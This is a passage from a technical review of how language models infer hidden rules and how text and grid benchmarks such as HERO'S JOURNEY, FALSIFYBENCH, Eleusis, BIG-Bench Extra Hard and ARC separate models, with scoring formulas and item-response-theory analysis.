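Research on models' internal workings also suggests that they do more than copy. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) gives symbols new meanings in every sequence, so a model can learn only from how the symbols relate to one another, and describes mechanisms that track these relations. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced a circuit for abstract rules in three model families and found that it was already working before the models became accurate. Transplanting internal activity between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17%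 to 88%. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have the internal machinery for using the rule.

### Scoring both the rule and the behaviour

In the text game *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) score the model's stated rule and its actions separately. In one task, the class of a castle's guardian determines the size of the weapon that defeats it, and its role determines the colour. If rangers require a colossal weapon and berserkers a grey one, a guardian who is both requires a colossal grey weapon. Other tasks hide both an extra step, such as a ritual, and its place in the sequence of actions.

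The demonstrations are records of earlier episodes and always contain enough information to recover the rule. In the weapon task, every class and role appears at least once, and some pairs of guardians share one trait but differ in the other. Without these pairs, a solver could not tell whether the class or the role determined the colour.

The language model Qwen3.5-27B scores each stated rule 0 if it is wrong, 1 if it is partly correct and 2 if it is correct. Two people also scored 99 of these rules, and Qwen agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Qwen's agreement with the two people was 0.84 and 0.79, and their agreement with each other was 0.795. Qwen was also one of the models tested, but its own rules scored among the lowest, so there is no sign that it favoured them.

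For behaviour, the score is the success rate multiplied by a measure of efficiency. If trying every option would take n attempts and the model succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is:

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With nine options, a model scores 1 if it succeeds on the first attempt, 0.25 on the third and 0 on the ninth, so a model that tries every option gets almost no credit.

Seven people, who each attempted some of the tasks, outscored the strongest of six models by an average of 13% on behaviour and 30% on stating the rule. Models that explained the rule better also tended to play more efficiently (a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people). But some models, most clearly Gemini 3.1 Flash, played fairly efficiently while scoring almost zero on their explanations.

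Copying may account for some of this. If the demonstrations include four different weapons and one of them is correct, a model that copies one at random succeeds a quarter of the time. To test this, Zheng and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations given to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. In one weapon task, the behaviour score rose and then fell as demonstrations were added, as did the chance of succeeding by copying. In most tasks, though, scores rose until there were enough demonstrations to determine the rule, then levelled off. Copying would not produce this pattern, so the models were probably using the rule at least some of the time.

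A model can also find the rule and still get a low behaviour score. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.10 higher on the weapon tasks and 0.27 higher on the tasks with hidden steps when it only had to name the right item or steps than when it had to act them out.

### When reasoning models did worse

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were worse at finding hidden rules than non-reasoning models. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference has a new title, *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, and more comparisons between models.

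The researchers gave eight models, four of them reasoning models, transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to state the rules. Each game mixed normal rules with special ones. In chess, a normal rule might let a piece move any distance diagonally, while a special rule might make it move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the real one.

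Most models found over 90% of the normal rules. On special rules, the reasoning models did worse in all four games. Some of them were much smaller than the models they were paired with, so Jin and colleagues also compared closer matches on chess. The table averages their results over six rules of each kind:

| Model | Reasoning model | Normal rules | Special rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 99% | 41% |
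| o1 | Yes | 99% | 17% |
| o3 | Yes | 99% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 93% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Yes | 97% | 17% |

Jin and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each reasoning step removes part of the remaining error but adds some noise. They conclude that there is an ideal number of steps, after which more reasoning makes the answer worse. But their formula doesn't imply this when every step works equally well. Let b be the squared error at the start, V the level at which the accumulated noise settles, and ρ² the fraction of the squared error that survives each step. The expected squared error after N steps is then:

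E(N) = bρ^(2N) + V(1 − ρ^(2N)) = V + (b − V)ρ^(2N)

Since ρ is between 0 and 1, ρ^(2N) shrinks with every step. If b is larger than V, the error keeps falling towards V. If b is smaller, the error rises from the start. More reasoning could still become harmful if later steps were noisier or moved in the wrong direction, but that would need separate evidence.

The mistakes in the models' written reasoning are more informative. The most common was arithmetic unrelated to the rule. For example, one piece moved any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically, but a model calculated the distances between the start and end squares and concluded that the piece could reach any square within about 8 units.

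Jin and colleagues then gave the reasoning models a template for their reasoning, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. With all three, the models found more special rules, and in most games they overtook the non-reasoning models. So the problem was how they reasoned, not reasoning itself. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step changed its average on special chess rules by less than a point.

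Some of the gap may also come from the test itself. The transcripts give only the start and end squares of each move, and a piece might move just three times, which may not be enough to determine its rule. A judge comparing descriptions might also reject "finish one row or one column away from the start" when the intended rule is "any distance in a straight line, then one square diagonally", although the two allow almost exactly the same moves. Three people agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on all 100 of the o3 rules they checked, but they were also comparing each rule with the intended one, so their agreement doesn't show whether another rule fitted the moves.

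### Why other tests favour reasoning models

Reasoning models did better on InductionBench, PBEBench and the respelled olympiad puzzles. PBEBench gives the clearest comparison because the same model, Qwen3-32B, solved far more of the easier items with reasoning than without.

These tests differ from the chess games in two ways that could matter. First, their examples usually rule out many more possibilities, so a model that checks a candidate rule against them can find out that it is wrong, whereas many wrong rules would fit three chess moves. Second, these tests mark answers by exact match or by running the model's rule, while Jin and colleagues relied on a judge's reading of the rule. Running a rule gives credit for correct rules with unusual wording, but the rule first has to be translated into code, which MatheMagic's verifier does. Nobody has yet run the chess games with more moves and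 executable rules, which would show how much each difference matters.

### Looking for evidence against a guess

The best-known test of how people check their own hypotheses is the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

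Many people first guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two". They then try 8, 10, 12, learn that it fits the real rule, and become more confident. But every set that fits their guess also fits the real rule, so such tests can't show that the guess is wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong, because it fits the real rule but not the guess.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right at their first announcement and 21 found it eventually. Those who were right the first time had proposed 1.79 sets that broke their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

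Testing examples that fit one's guess can expose a wrong guess, although psychologists often call the preference for such tests confirmation bias. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers that go up by two", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but breaks the rule. Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that the best kind of test depends on whether the guess is too narrow or too broad.

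Banatt, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *WILT*, gave models 50 hidden rules about sets of three numbers, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14, one more than the reasoning model o1-mini. Jhaveri and colleagues ran a similar game with up to 45 turns and tested three models with their thinking mode on and off:

| Model | Found the rule: off | Found the rule: on | Tests against the guess, per test for it: off | Tests against the guess, per test for it: on |
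|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking helped all three models find more rules, even though they tested against their guesses less often. They may have made better guesses or used the replies better.

Prompts that encouraged counterexamples raised the average success rate of the six thinking configurations from 42% to 56%. The first prompt was an instruction to build a set that was the opposite of the model's last one in some respect. The second was an instruction to find two complementary rules, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. Without thinking mode, the first prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%, perhaps because keeping track of two rules was too hard for those models.

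### Hidden categories instead of numbers

Models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task in training, so *FALSIFYBENCH* replaces the numbers with words. One game starts with "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis". The hidden rule is that all three are animals, but a player is likely to guess something too narrow, such as vertebrates, which also fits all three. To discover the mistake, the player has to propose something outside its guess, such as three insects.

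Twelve models played 100 games each, with at most 20 turns per game. A second copy of the same model knew the rule and answered the player. Reasoning models scored highest, with GPT-5.2-Chat at 75% and GPT-OSS-120B at 68%. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 41%. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, scored only 12% and 21%, lower than every model without reasoning.

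The stronger reasoning models were much more likely to propose tests that didn't fit their own guesses. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests fitted its current guess, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Across the twelve models, those that proposed more tests fitting their guesses tended to find fewer rules (a rank correlation of −0.78). The results show that some models now look for counterexamples without being told to, at least in this game. However, the games are designed to favour tests outside the guess, so such tests may not help as much with other rules.

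When the models failed, they had often shifted to rules about spelling, such as "all the items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such rule in 92% of the games it lost.

The answering model also made mistakes, sometimes calling animals non-animals or the reverse. Humans checked one test and one final guess per game and found that most models judged correctly 85% to 95% of the time. In a statistical analysis, these errors had little effect on which model won, but using the same reliable judge for all players would have made the scores easier to compare.

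### Knowing when to guess

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, a wrong guess costs only a turn. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, made wrong guesses more expensive in a benchmark based on the card game Eleusis. A hidden rule determines which cards the player may add to a line, such as "colours must alternate". On each turn, the model plays one of its 12 cards, learns whether the card fits, and can guess the rule. It has 30 turns and scores:

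(31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong guesses

A model that finds the rule on turn 12 after one wrong guess gets 17 points. Once the model has a candidate rule, guessing it immediately instead of a turn later gains 1 point if the rule is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. Guessing immediately therefore raises the expected score when the rule is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

Louapre converts each guess into code and compares it with the real rule on 100 random continuations of the game. Because these start from the current line of cards, a guess can count as correct without being the intended rule. If the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card was red, only red cards can follow, so "only red cards" counts as correct. This is fair to the model, which could not have learned more by playing on.

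Each of the 12 entrants, which included one model at two reasoning settings, played three rounds on each of 26 rules. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 17.0, followed by Kimi K2 with 16.2. GPT-5.2 found the rule in 95% of its rounds, more than any other model, but scored only about 15 because it waited an average of 3.5 turns to guess after finding the rule. Scores therefore partly reflect how cautious a model is. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 lost points by guessing too early.

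All the models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence in a rule, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Louapre did not measure whether the models chose cards that could disprove their rules, and had no human players for comparison. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive grid games, also tests how models explore.

Every model always found some rules, such as "only red cards". The models found the rule that ranks must come in pairs, such as two sixes and then two nines, only 8% of the time. In one game with the pairs rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed the pairs but added that odd positions must be spades, even positions must be diamonds, and each rank could appear only twice. The suits had happened to alternate that way so far, but the limit of two cards per rank was already false because the line contained a third nine.

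## Checking whether a text-only test separates models

Every model in Louapre's card game found the rule "only red cards", so that item does not separate them. A test made mostly of such items does little to separate models, even if its answer key is perfect. Test authors can check the models' results to see whether a text-only test of rule inference has this problem.

### How large a difference has to be

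Suppose two models answer 200 items and score 97% and 98%, a difference of two items. On another 200 items of the same kind, both scores would probably change a little. The standard error measures how much the difference between them would typically vary. For scores p₁ and p₂ on n items, it is:

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points for scores of 97% and 98%, which is more than the 1-point difference. For scores of 50% and 60%, the standard error is about 5 points and the difference is 10. Researchers usually want a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which the 50% and 60% scores only just meet. Meeting that threshold takes about 190 items for scores of 50% and 60%, but about 1,900 for 97% and 98%.

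The formula usually overstates the standard error when both models answer the same items, because they tend to fail the same ones. Suppose the model that scored 60% solved 30 items that the other failed, and failed 10 that the other solved. The standard error is then about 3 points instead of 5. Other researchers can make this calculation only if the author publishes each model's result on every item.

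PBEBench-Lite clearly separated GPT-5 (72.4%) from gpt-oss-120b (62.5%), since the standard error with 1,008 items is about 2 points. In one of Hua and colleagues' comparisons on InductionBench, o3-mini scored 90% and o1-mini 80%. This gap is about as wide, but the comparison used only ten functions, so o3-mini solved just one more than o1-mini.

### How many text benchmarks have stopped separating the best models

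*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar calculation to 60 text benchmarks. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models and those models score near the highest it allows. It uses the term stagnation when the best models cluster at lower scores, which may change as models improve.

One study of 60 benchmarks divided the gap between the first and fifth models on each leaderboard by the gap's standard error. It converted the result, R, into an index, e^(−R²), which is 1 when the models tie and approaches 0 as they spread out. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. LiveBench, which is updated regularly to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 even though its best models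 scored only about 79%.

The exact count of 29 deserves little weight. To keep very large benchmarks from distorting the results, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so MATH-500 counts as having about 22. With all 500, its index would be 0.14, which they would label "low", while LiveBench's would still be about 0.7. When they checked this choice, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% kept the same label.

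Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since fewer items mean a larger standard error. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping test items private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private items.

Akhtar and colleagues left out benchmarks with images, so their results can't show whether visual tests keep separating models for longer than text tests do. But about half of the text benchmarks still separated the best models to some extent, so a text-only format doesn't by itself stop a test from separating them.

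### What a single item contributes

An overall score doesn't show which items are at fault. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives every model an ability θ and every item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. In a common version, the probability that a model solves an item is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty solves it half the time, and a larger a makes the probability rise more steeply around that point. An item's information is how much it helps to estimate a model's ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the formula:

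information = a²P(1 − P)

The table compares items with the same a.

| Chance that the model solves the item | P(1 − P) | Items needed to match one with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 12.8 |

An item that a model solves half the time is therefore about 13 times as informative as one it solves 98% of the time. The formula is symmetrical, so an item the model solves 2% of the time is just as uninformative.

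*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that doubling an item's discrimination, a, quadruples the information, but this is true only if P, the probability of a correct answer, stays the same. If a model's ability is 2 units above an item's difficulty, raising a from 1 to 2 increases P from 88% to 98%, so the information falls from 0.105 to 0.071. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which analysed a sentence-completion test, higher discrimination also made little difference when an item's difficulty was far from the model's ability. An author should therefore match the difficulty to the models before trying to raise the items' discrimination.

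The theory also assumes that a more able model has a better chance of getting each item right (*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, 2026). Rule-inference tests can break this assumption. Grok 4 beat GPT-5.4 on the basic task in Batzoglou's logic benchmark, but scored 40 points lower when some facts were hidden. The method in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* adds a term for how well each model suits each item. A simpler option is to report a separate score for each kind of rule.

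### Why scores bunch together

When items are too easy, even weak models do well. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) gives an example from outside rule inference, the SNIPS test, in which models sort smart-home requests into seven types. Of 41 models, 32 scored above 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% but did very poorly on the other tests.

When items are too hard, several models tie at or near zero, as they did on the hard OEIS sequences. Giving credit for each correct term separated those models better.

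Harder questions don't necessarily separate models better. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Questions on high school government and politics separated the models best. College mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics were relatively difficult but separated them worst. Guessing may partly explain this, since a model that can't solve a four-option question still has a one-in-four chance of getting it right.

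Models may be able to answer items they recognise without inferring the rule. GPT-5.6 Luna answered most of Zhang and colleagues' questions from the language's name alone, so the test could not measure how well it used the example sentences. Test designers can detect this problem by removing the examples or changing the symbols. Recognition can also exaggerate the differences between models if only some of them saw the items in training.

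An ambiguous or incorrect answer key limits every score. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) allows for this with a more general formula, in which c is the chance of guessing correctly and d is the highest chance of success that any model can have:

information = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / [(d − c)²P(1 − P)]

With c = 0 and d = 1, this reduces to the simpler formula. If the key rejects a fifth of the answers it should accept, d = 0.8. The information then falls from 0.25a² to 0.17a² for a model that would otherwise solve the item half the time, and from 0.0196a² to about 0.0015a² for one that would otherwise solve it 98% of the time, so a faulty key does the most harm when comparing strong models.

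If strong models have similar scores below 100% and give the same "wrong" answers to the same items, that is a good reason to check the answer key. For example, they might all continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 31 when the key has 32. Akhtar and colleagues cite a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

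Having a model write its rule as a program can also push scores to the ceiling. In *Separating deductive and inductive reasoning in LLMs*, the newsletter bdtechtalks describes SolverLearner, a method in which the model proposes a Python function that fits the examples and a code interpreter runs it. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 typically scored 100% with this method on the inductive tasks that SolverLearner's developers tried in 2024. GPT-4 still had to find the rule, but the interpreter prevented mistakes in applying it.

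If there are few possible rules, a program can find the right one by trying them all. An author can check for this by running a simple search program on the items, or by comparing models with and without code tools. On the basic task in Batzoglou's benchmark, for instance, a conventional solver beat every language model.

### Training on the same kind of puzzle

A developer can also train a model on puzzles like those in the test. *Code-driven Number Sequence Calculation*, published in October 2025, shows how much this can raise a score. The researchers collected number sequences from websites and had a language model turn each one into a programming problem with a short story and two worked cases. To solve the problem, a program had to produce the right numbers at five to seven other positions in the sequence.

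The resulting training data, CodeSeq, has two parts. The first contains 5,487 worked solutions. When a program failed a case, a second model explained why and the first model tried again, and the researchers included these corrections in the written reasoning. The second part contains 1,543 problems for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions. The researchers chose problems that a model of similar size solved at most 46% of the time, and gave larger rewards for the harder ones.

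They trained two small models and tested them on 200 new problems:

| Model | Before training | Worked solutions only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 36.4% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 9.3% | 13.4% | 40.4% | 44.2% |

The special reward did not matter much. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, reinforcement learning still raised Qwen's score to 61.9%.

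On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 75.7%, o3-mini 73.2% and DeepSeek-R1 62.2%. Training therefore reduced Qwen's gap to Claude from 49 points to 6. With 200 problems, a 6-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5, so the test could no longer reliably separate a small model from one of the best models of the time.

A large gain on one kind of puzzle with little gain elsewhere is a sign of this sort of training. On ARC, a benchmark of grid puzzles, Qwen's score rose only from 0% to 0.9%, while o3-mini scored 34.5% and Claude scored 23.8%. But ARC was too hard for Qwen even after training, so a small improvement in induction would not have shown up in its score.

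Qwen also gained 2 to 4 points on three coding tests, which the researchers attribute partly to better inductive reasoning. Another explanation is that the problems mostly train coding. The researchers checked each problem by having another model work out the answers to the two worked cases from the description and the inputs, so the description contains much or all of the rule. The solver's main job may be to turn that rule into code.

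### A set of text tasks that reached the ceiling

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 text reasoning tasks from 2022, became too easy for the best models, which had nearly perfect scores on many of the tasks by early 2025. Researchers at Google replaced every task with a harder one that tests a similar skill, and called the new set BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The best reasoning model scored 44.8% on it and the best general-purpose model 9.8%.

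At least two of the new tasks involve inferring rules. In one old task, a model had to pick which of two sentences had its adjectives in the usual English order, which it could do from its knowledge of English. The new version uses an invented order that the model has to work out from examples. Another new task uses puzzles from linguistics olympiads.

Scores on the new set have since risen. Google DeepMind reports 74.4% for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, from spring 2026. This is probably an average over all the questions. The best model of 2025 scored 54.2% by that measure. The 44.8% figure is instead a harmonic mean over the tasks, which penalises uneven results. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%.

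Scores on the new set also vary widely between models. Google DeepMind's other Gemma 4 models scored between 21.9% and 64.8%, and the older Gemma 3 27B scored 19.3% without reasoning. But these scores are averages over all the tasks, so they don't show how well the two rule-inference tasks separate models.

Akhtar and colleagues still count the original BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, possibly because they compared the top five models on a leaderboard, and many leaderboards omit new models. An average over many tasks can also separate models after most of the tasks have become too easy, because the few difficult tasks still separate them.

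### Text tests that still spread models

Several text-only tests, including LingOly-TOO's respelled puzzles and the basic task in Batzoglou's benchmark, have separated the models researchers tried on them. The best scores on both were only about 50%, and the models Hua and colleagues tested scored even lower on the hardest generated items.

Some of the strongest models can be nearly tied even on a test with a wide range of scores. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example, were only 0.2 points apart on Batzoglou's basic task. Many of the results on generated and obfuscated items come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Wizwand now lists a best score above 90% on PBEBench-Lite, so that test may soon be too easy for the best models.

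Results from newer models give some evidence that a text-only test can separate models. Scores on C-test ONE varied widely, with GPT-5.6 Sol well ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unpublished 2026 olympiad problems, Claude Opus 4.8's automatic score was 19 points above the next system's, but there were only five problems.

These results suggest that text-only tests can separate models. A text test may well fail to separate a particular group of models, but new items or harder rules can often fix that. Switching to pictures doesn't guarantee a wider spread, since models' scores can also be close together on grid puzzles given as images.

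### Repairing a test, starting with the cheapest change

The easiest change is to drop uninformative items, which an author can identify from existing results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) started with 5,255 items from safety benchmarks and found many that nearly every model passed or nearly every model failed. It describes how to build a short test from the informative ones. On several of the benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking*, a few items provided most of the information.

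Dropping items saves money but does not add information. If the author removes 180 items that both the 97% and 98% models solved, their scores become 70% and 80%. The models are still two items apart, and the standard error rises to 14 points because only 20 items are left. To separate them better, the author has to spend the savings on new items of the right difficulty.

The estimates for individual items can also be unreliable. If an item divides the tested models perfectly, the calculation never settles on a value for a, and this is more likely when there are few models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that estimated information fell to almost zero for many items at the extremes of ability, including among the strongest models. Accounting for uncertainty in the estimates changed which items looked useful. For a model stronger than three quarters of the others, the item rankings with and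 without this adjustment had a correlation of −0.40. It is therefore safer to check a shortened test on models that were not used to choose its items.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* checks whether an item will be useful for future models by measuring how steeply the probability of solving it rises with model ability, at the level of the best current model. If the slope there is steep, a better model should be noticeably more likely to solve the item.

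Making the rules more complex is easy when a program generates the items. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Inductive Reasoning Capabilities and Problem Solving* (2024), Chen, Sætre and Miyao found that perfect accuracy on a small version of a problem did not guarantee the same accuracy on a larger one. Longer rules can also widen the gap between models. On PBEBench, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b were 10 points apart with ten rewrites and 39 points apart with twenty, although they had different numbers of attempts. With thirty rewrites, even GPT-5 was near the lowest possible score. A mixture of difficulties works better than one very hard setting because it gives each model some items that it solves about half the time.

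Obfuscation takes more work when the items come from real languages, because each puzzle needs its own respelling rules and someone has to check that it still has a solution. For generated items, an author can use neutral symbols from the start with almost no extra work. Obfuscation is most useful when models recognise the items, but it does not necessarily spread the scores. If every model loses the same number of points, the gaps stay the same, and weaker models may reach the floor.

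If scores still bunch together, an author can compare how many tokens or attempts the models needed. This can be the most expensive option, because a fair comparison may require running every model at several reasoning settings. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) did this for a different kind of task, which involves working out what context-dependent words refer to:

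| Model | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | 96.5% | $0.0030 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | $0.0556 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning setting | 89.4% | $0.0022 |

The accuracies are within about 7 points of each other, but GPT-5.2 cost 25 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash and used seven times as many reasoning tokens. These differences are useful for choosing a model but are a poor measure of reasoning ability, because companies set their own prices and Gemini 3 Flash's provider reported no reasoning tokens at its two lowest settings. More reasoning did not always help either, as Gemini 3 Pro did worse on its high setting than on its low one.

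The number of attempts is easier to compare between companies, and rule-inference games can record it without extra runs. Louapre's scoring takes the number of attempts into account, so two models that find every rule can still get different scores.

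## Why test designers turn to grid puzzles, and how long these kept models apart

When a text test no longer distinguishes between models, a designer can also switch to puzzles about shapes and colours on a grid. The best-known set is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It now has three versions, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, develops them and runs contests with prize money.

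### One task, worked through

An ARC task shows a few pairs of grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and then a new "before" grid. The median number of pairs is three, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the Foundation's report on that year's contest. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. In this small made-up task, 0 stands for black, 2 for red and 3 for green:

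```
Demonstration 1
3 3 3 0 3 0 3      3 3 3 0 3 0 3
3 0 3 0 3 0 3  ->  3 2 3 0 3 0 3
3 3 3 0 3 3 3      3 3 3 0 3 3 3

Demonstration 2
0 3 3 3 3          0 3 3 3 3
0 3 0 0 3      ->  0 3 2 2 3
0 3 3 3 3          0 3 3 3 3

New case
3 3 3 0 3 3 3
3 0 0 0 3 0 3  ->  ?
3 3 3 0 3 0 3
0 0 0 0 3 3 3
```

In the first demonstration, the hole in the green ring turns red, but nothing changes inside the U shape next to it, which is open at the top. In the second, the ring is wider and both cells of its hole turn red. The intended rule is to fill any black area that green completely surrounds with red. In the new case, the shape on the left is open on its right side, so it doesn't change. The ring on the right gets two red cells, which makes the second row 3 0 0 0 3 2 3 and the third row 3 3 3 0 3 2 3.

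A grid puzzle can be as ambiguous as a list puzzle. The rule "turn a black cell red if the cells directly above and below it are green" also fits both demonstrations. In the new case, this rule would colour two cells inside the open shape and leave the ring's hole black. A third demonstration, with a shape open at the side, would rule it out.

### What grids offer that text does not

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. A test of this has to control for what solvers already know, so he wanted new tasks that rely only on knowledge everyone shares. He and the later ARC papers give several reasons for using grids, most of which apply to good text items too.

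Test designers turn to grid puzzles partly because ARC tasks need no language or specialised facts. This is an advantage over translation puzzles, where a solver has to know English and may already know the other language, but little or no advantage over the strings in InductionBench or the lists in MIRAGE, which use only letters or small numbers.

ARC also uses only a stated set of concepts, called Core Knowledge. These include objects, basic whole-number arithmetic, and simple topology, such as whether something is inside or outside a shape. Children typically acquire them before age four. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, notes that ARC draws on only part of this knowledge.

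Core Knowledge, though, only loosely limits which rules are possible. Both rules for the made-up task stay within it, yet they give different answers. InductionBench specifies the exact class of rule and gives enough examples to identify the rule, so a test designer who mainly wants one defensible answer can do better with string tasks. Core Knowledge is more useful for comparing models with people, because it reduces the advantage of knowing more.

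Every ARC task has its own rule, and the Foundation keeps the tasks for official scores private, so the answers are hard to memorise. Generators for text benchmarks can also produce new items, but a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones, as the CodeSeq researchers did with number sequences. The Foundation believes that developers have done this with ARC, deliberately or not. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a process in which a model invents more tasks of the same kind, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the working, potentially millions of times.

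As evidence, the report cites some of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, which refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses those colour codes, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours. This is good evidence that Google trained the model on ARC material. But that material may have been only the public tasks, and the example doesn't show how much the training raised the model's score.

For ARC-AGI-3, the designers also checked that new tasks differed from one another. If one program could solve two tasks and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the tasks were probably too similar. Someone writing text items could run the same check on a list of rules.

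Another argument for grids is that their answers are too large to guess at random. The answer to the made-up task has 28 cells, each with ten possible colours, so there are 10²⁸ possible grids. But a solver who has noticed that only black areas inside green shapes turn red has about four sensible candidates, since each of the two areas is either filled or not. Copying the new grid unchanged gets 26 of the 28 cells right, so ARC needs exact-match scoring for the same reason that translation puzzles do. Text items that ask for a whole sentence or a long list are also hard to guess.

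Finally, the designers check that people can solve the tasks. More than 400 people without special training helped test ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks take about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games, ten people tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. When it reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game met this standard. A typical person can't solve them all, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Testing items on people is also good practice for text benchmarks, and the linguistics olympiads already do it on a large scale.

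Holes, symmetry and touching shapes are easy to show on a grid but awkward to express in a string of letters, so a test of whether a model can infer spatial rules needs something like a grid. The other advantages of grid puzzles come mostly from careful design.

### Puzzles about pictures, sent as numbers

People see ARC tasks as coloured squares on a screen, but language models have usually received them as text, in rows of numbers like the ones above. For example, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the ARC-AGI-3 input as a 64×64 grid of colour numbers in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC is therefore visual in that its rules concern shapes, though the model often receives no image.

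This makes some simple rules harder to notice. The cell directly below another comes seven numbers later in the made-up task's new case and 64 numbers later in ARC-AGI-3, so a model receives a vertical line that is obvious to a person as widely spaced digits.

If ARC scores spread widely when models read the grids as rows of numbers, that is evidence against the claim that text-only tests fail to separate models. It doesn't show whether pictures would separate them better.

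The number format doesn't always prevent a model from solving a puzzle. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no added software and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. The Foundation concludes that neither perception nor input format limits the best models. But on another game the same model scored 0.0% with and without the harness, so the evidence is stronger for some games than for others.

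Two of the three leading entries in the ARC-AGI-3 contest at the end of June 2026 sent images of the board to Gemma 4 31B, according to ARC Prize. The winner, The Duck, could choose among an image, the rows of characters and a tool for zooming in. Its developers, Tufa Labs, credited their gains to using several formats and to better base models. To isolate the effect of a picture, researchers need to give the same model the same puzzle as text and as an image, as some have done with ConceptARC, a related set of grid puzzles.

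### How long each version lasted

The main results show how quickly scores rose on each version:

| Version | Date | System | Score |
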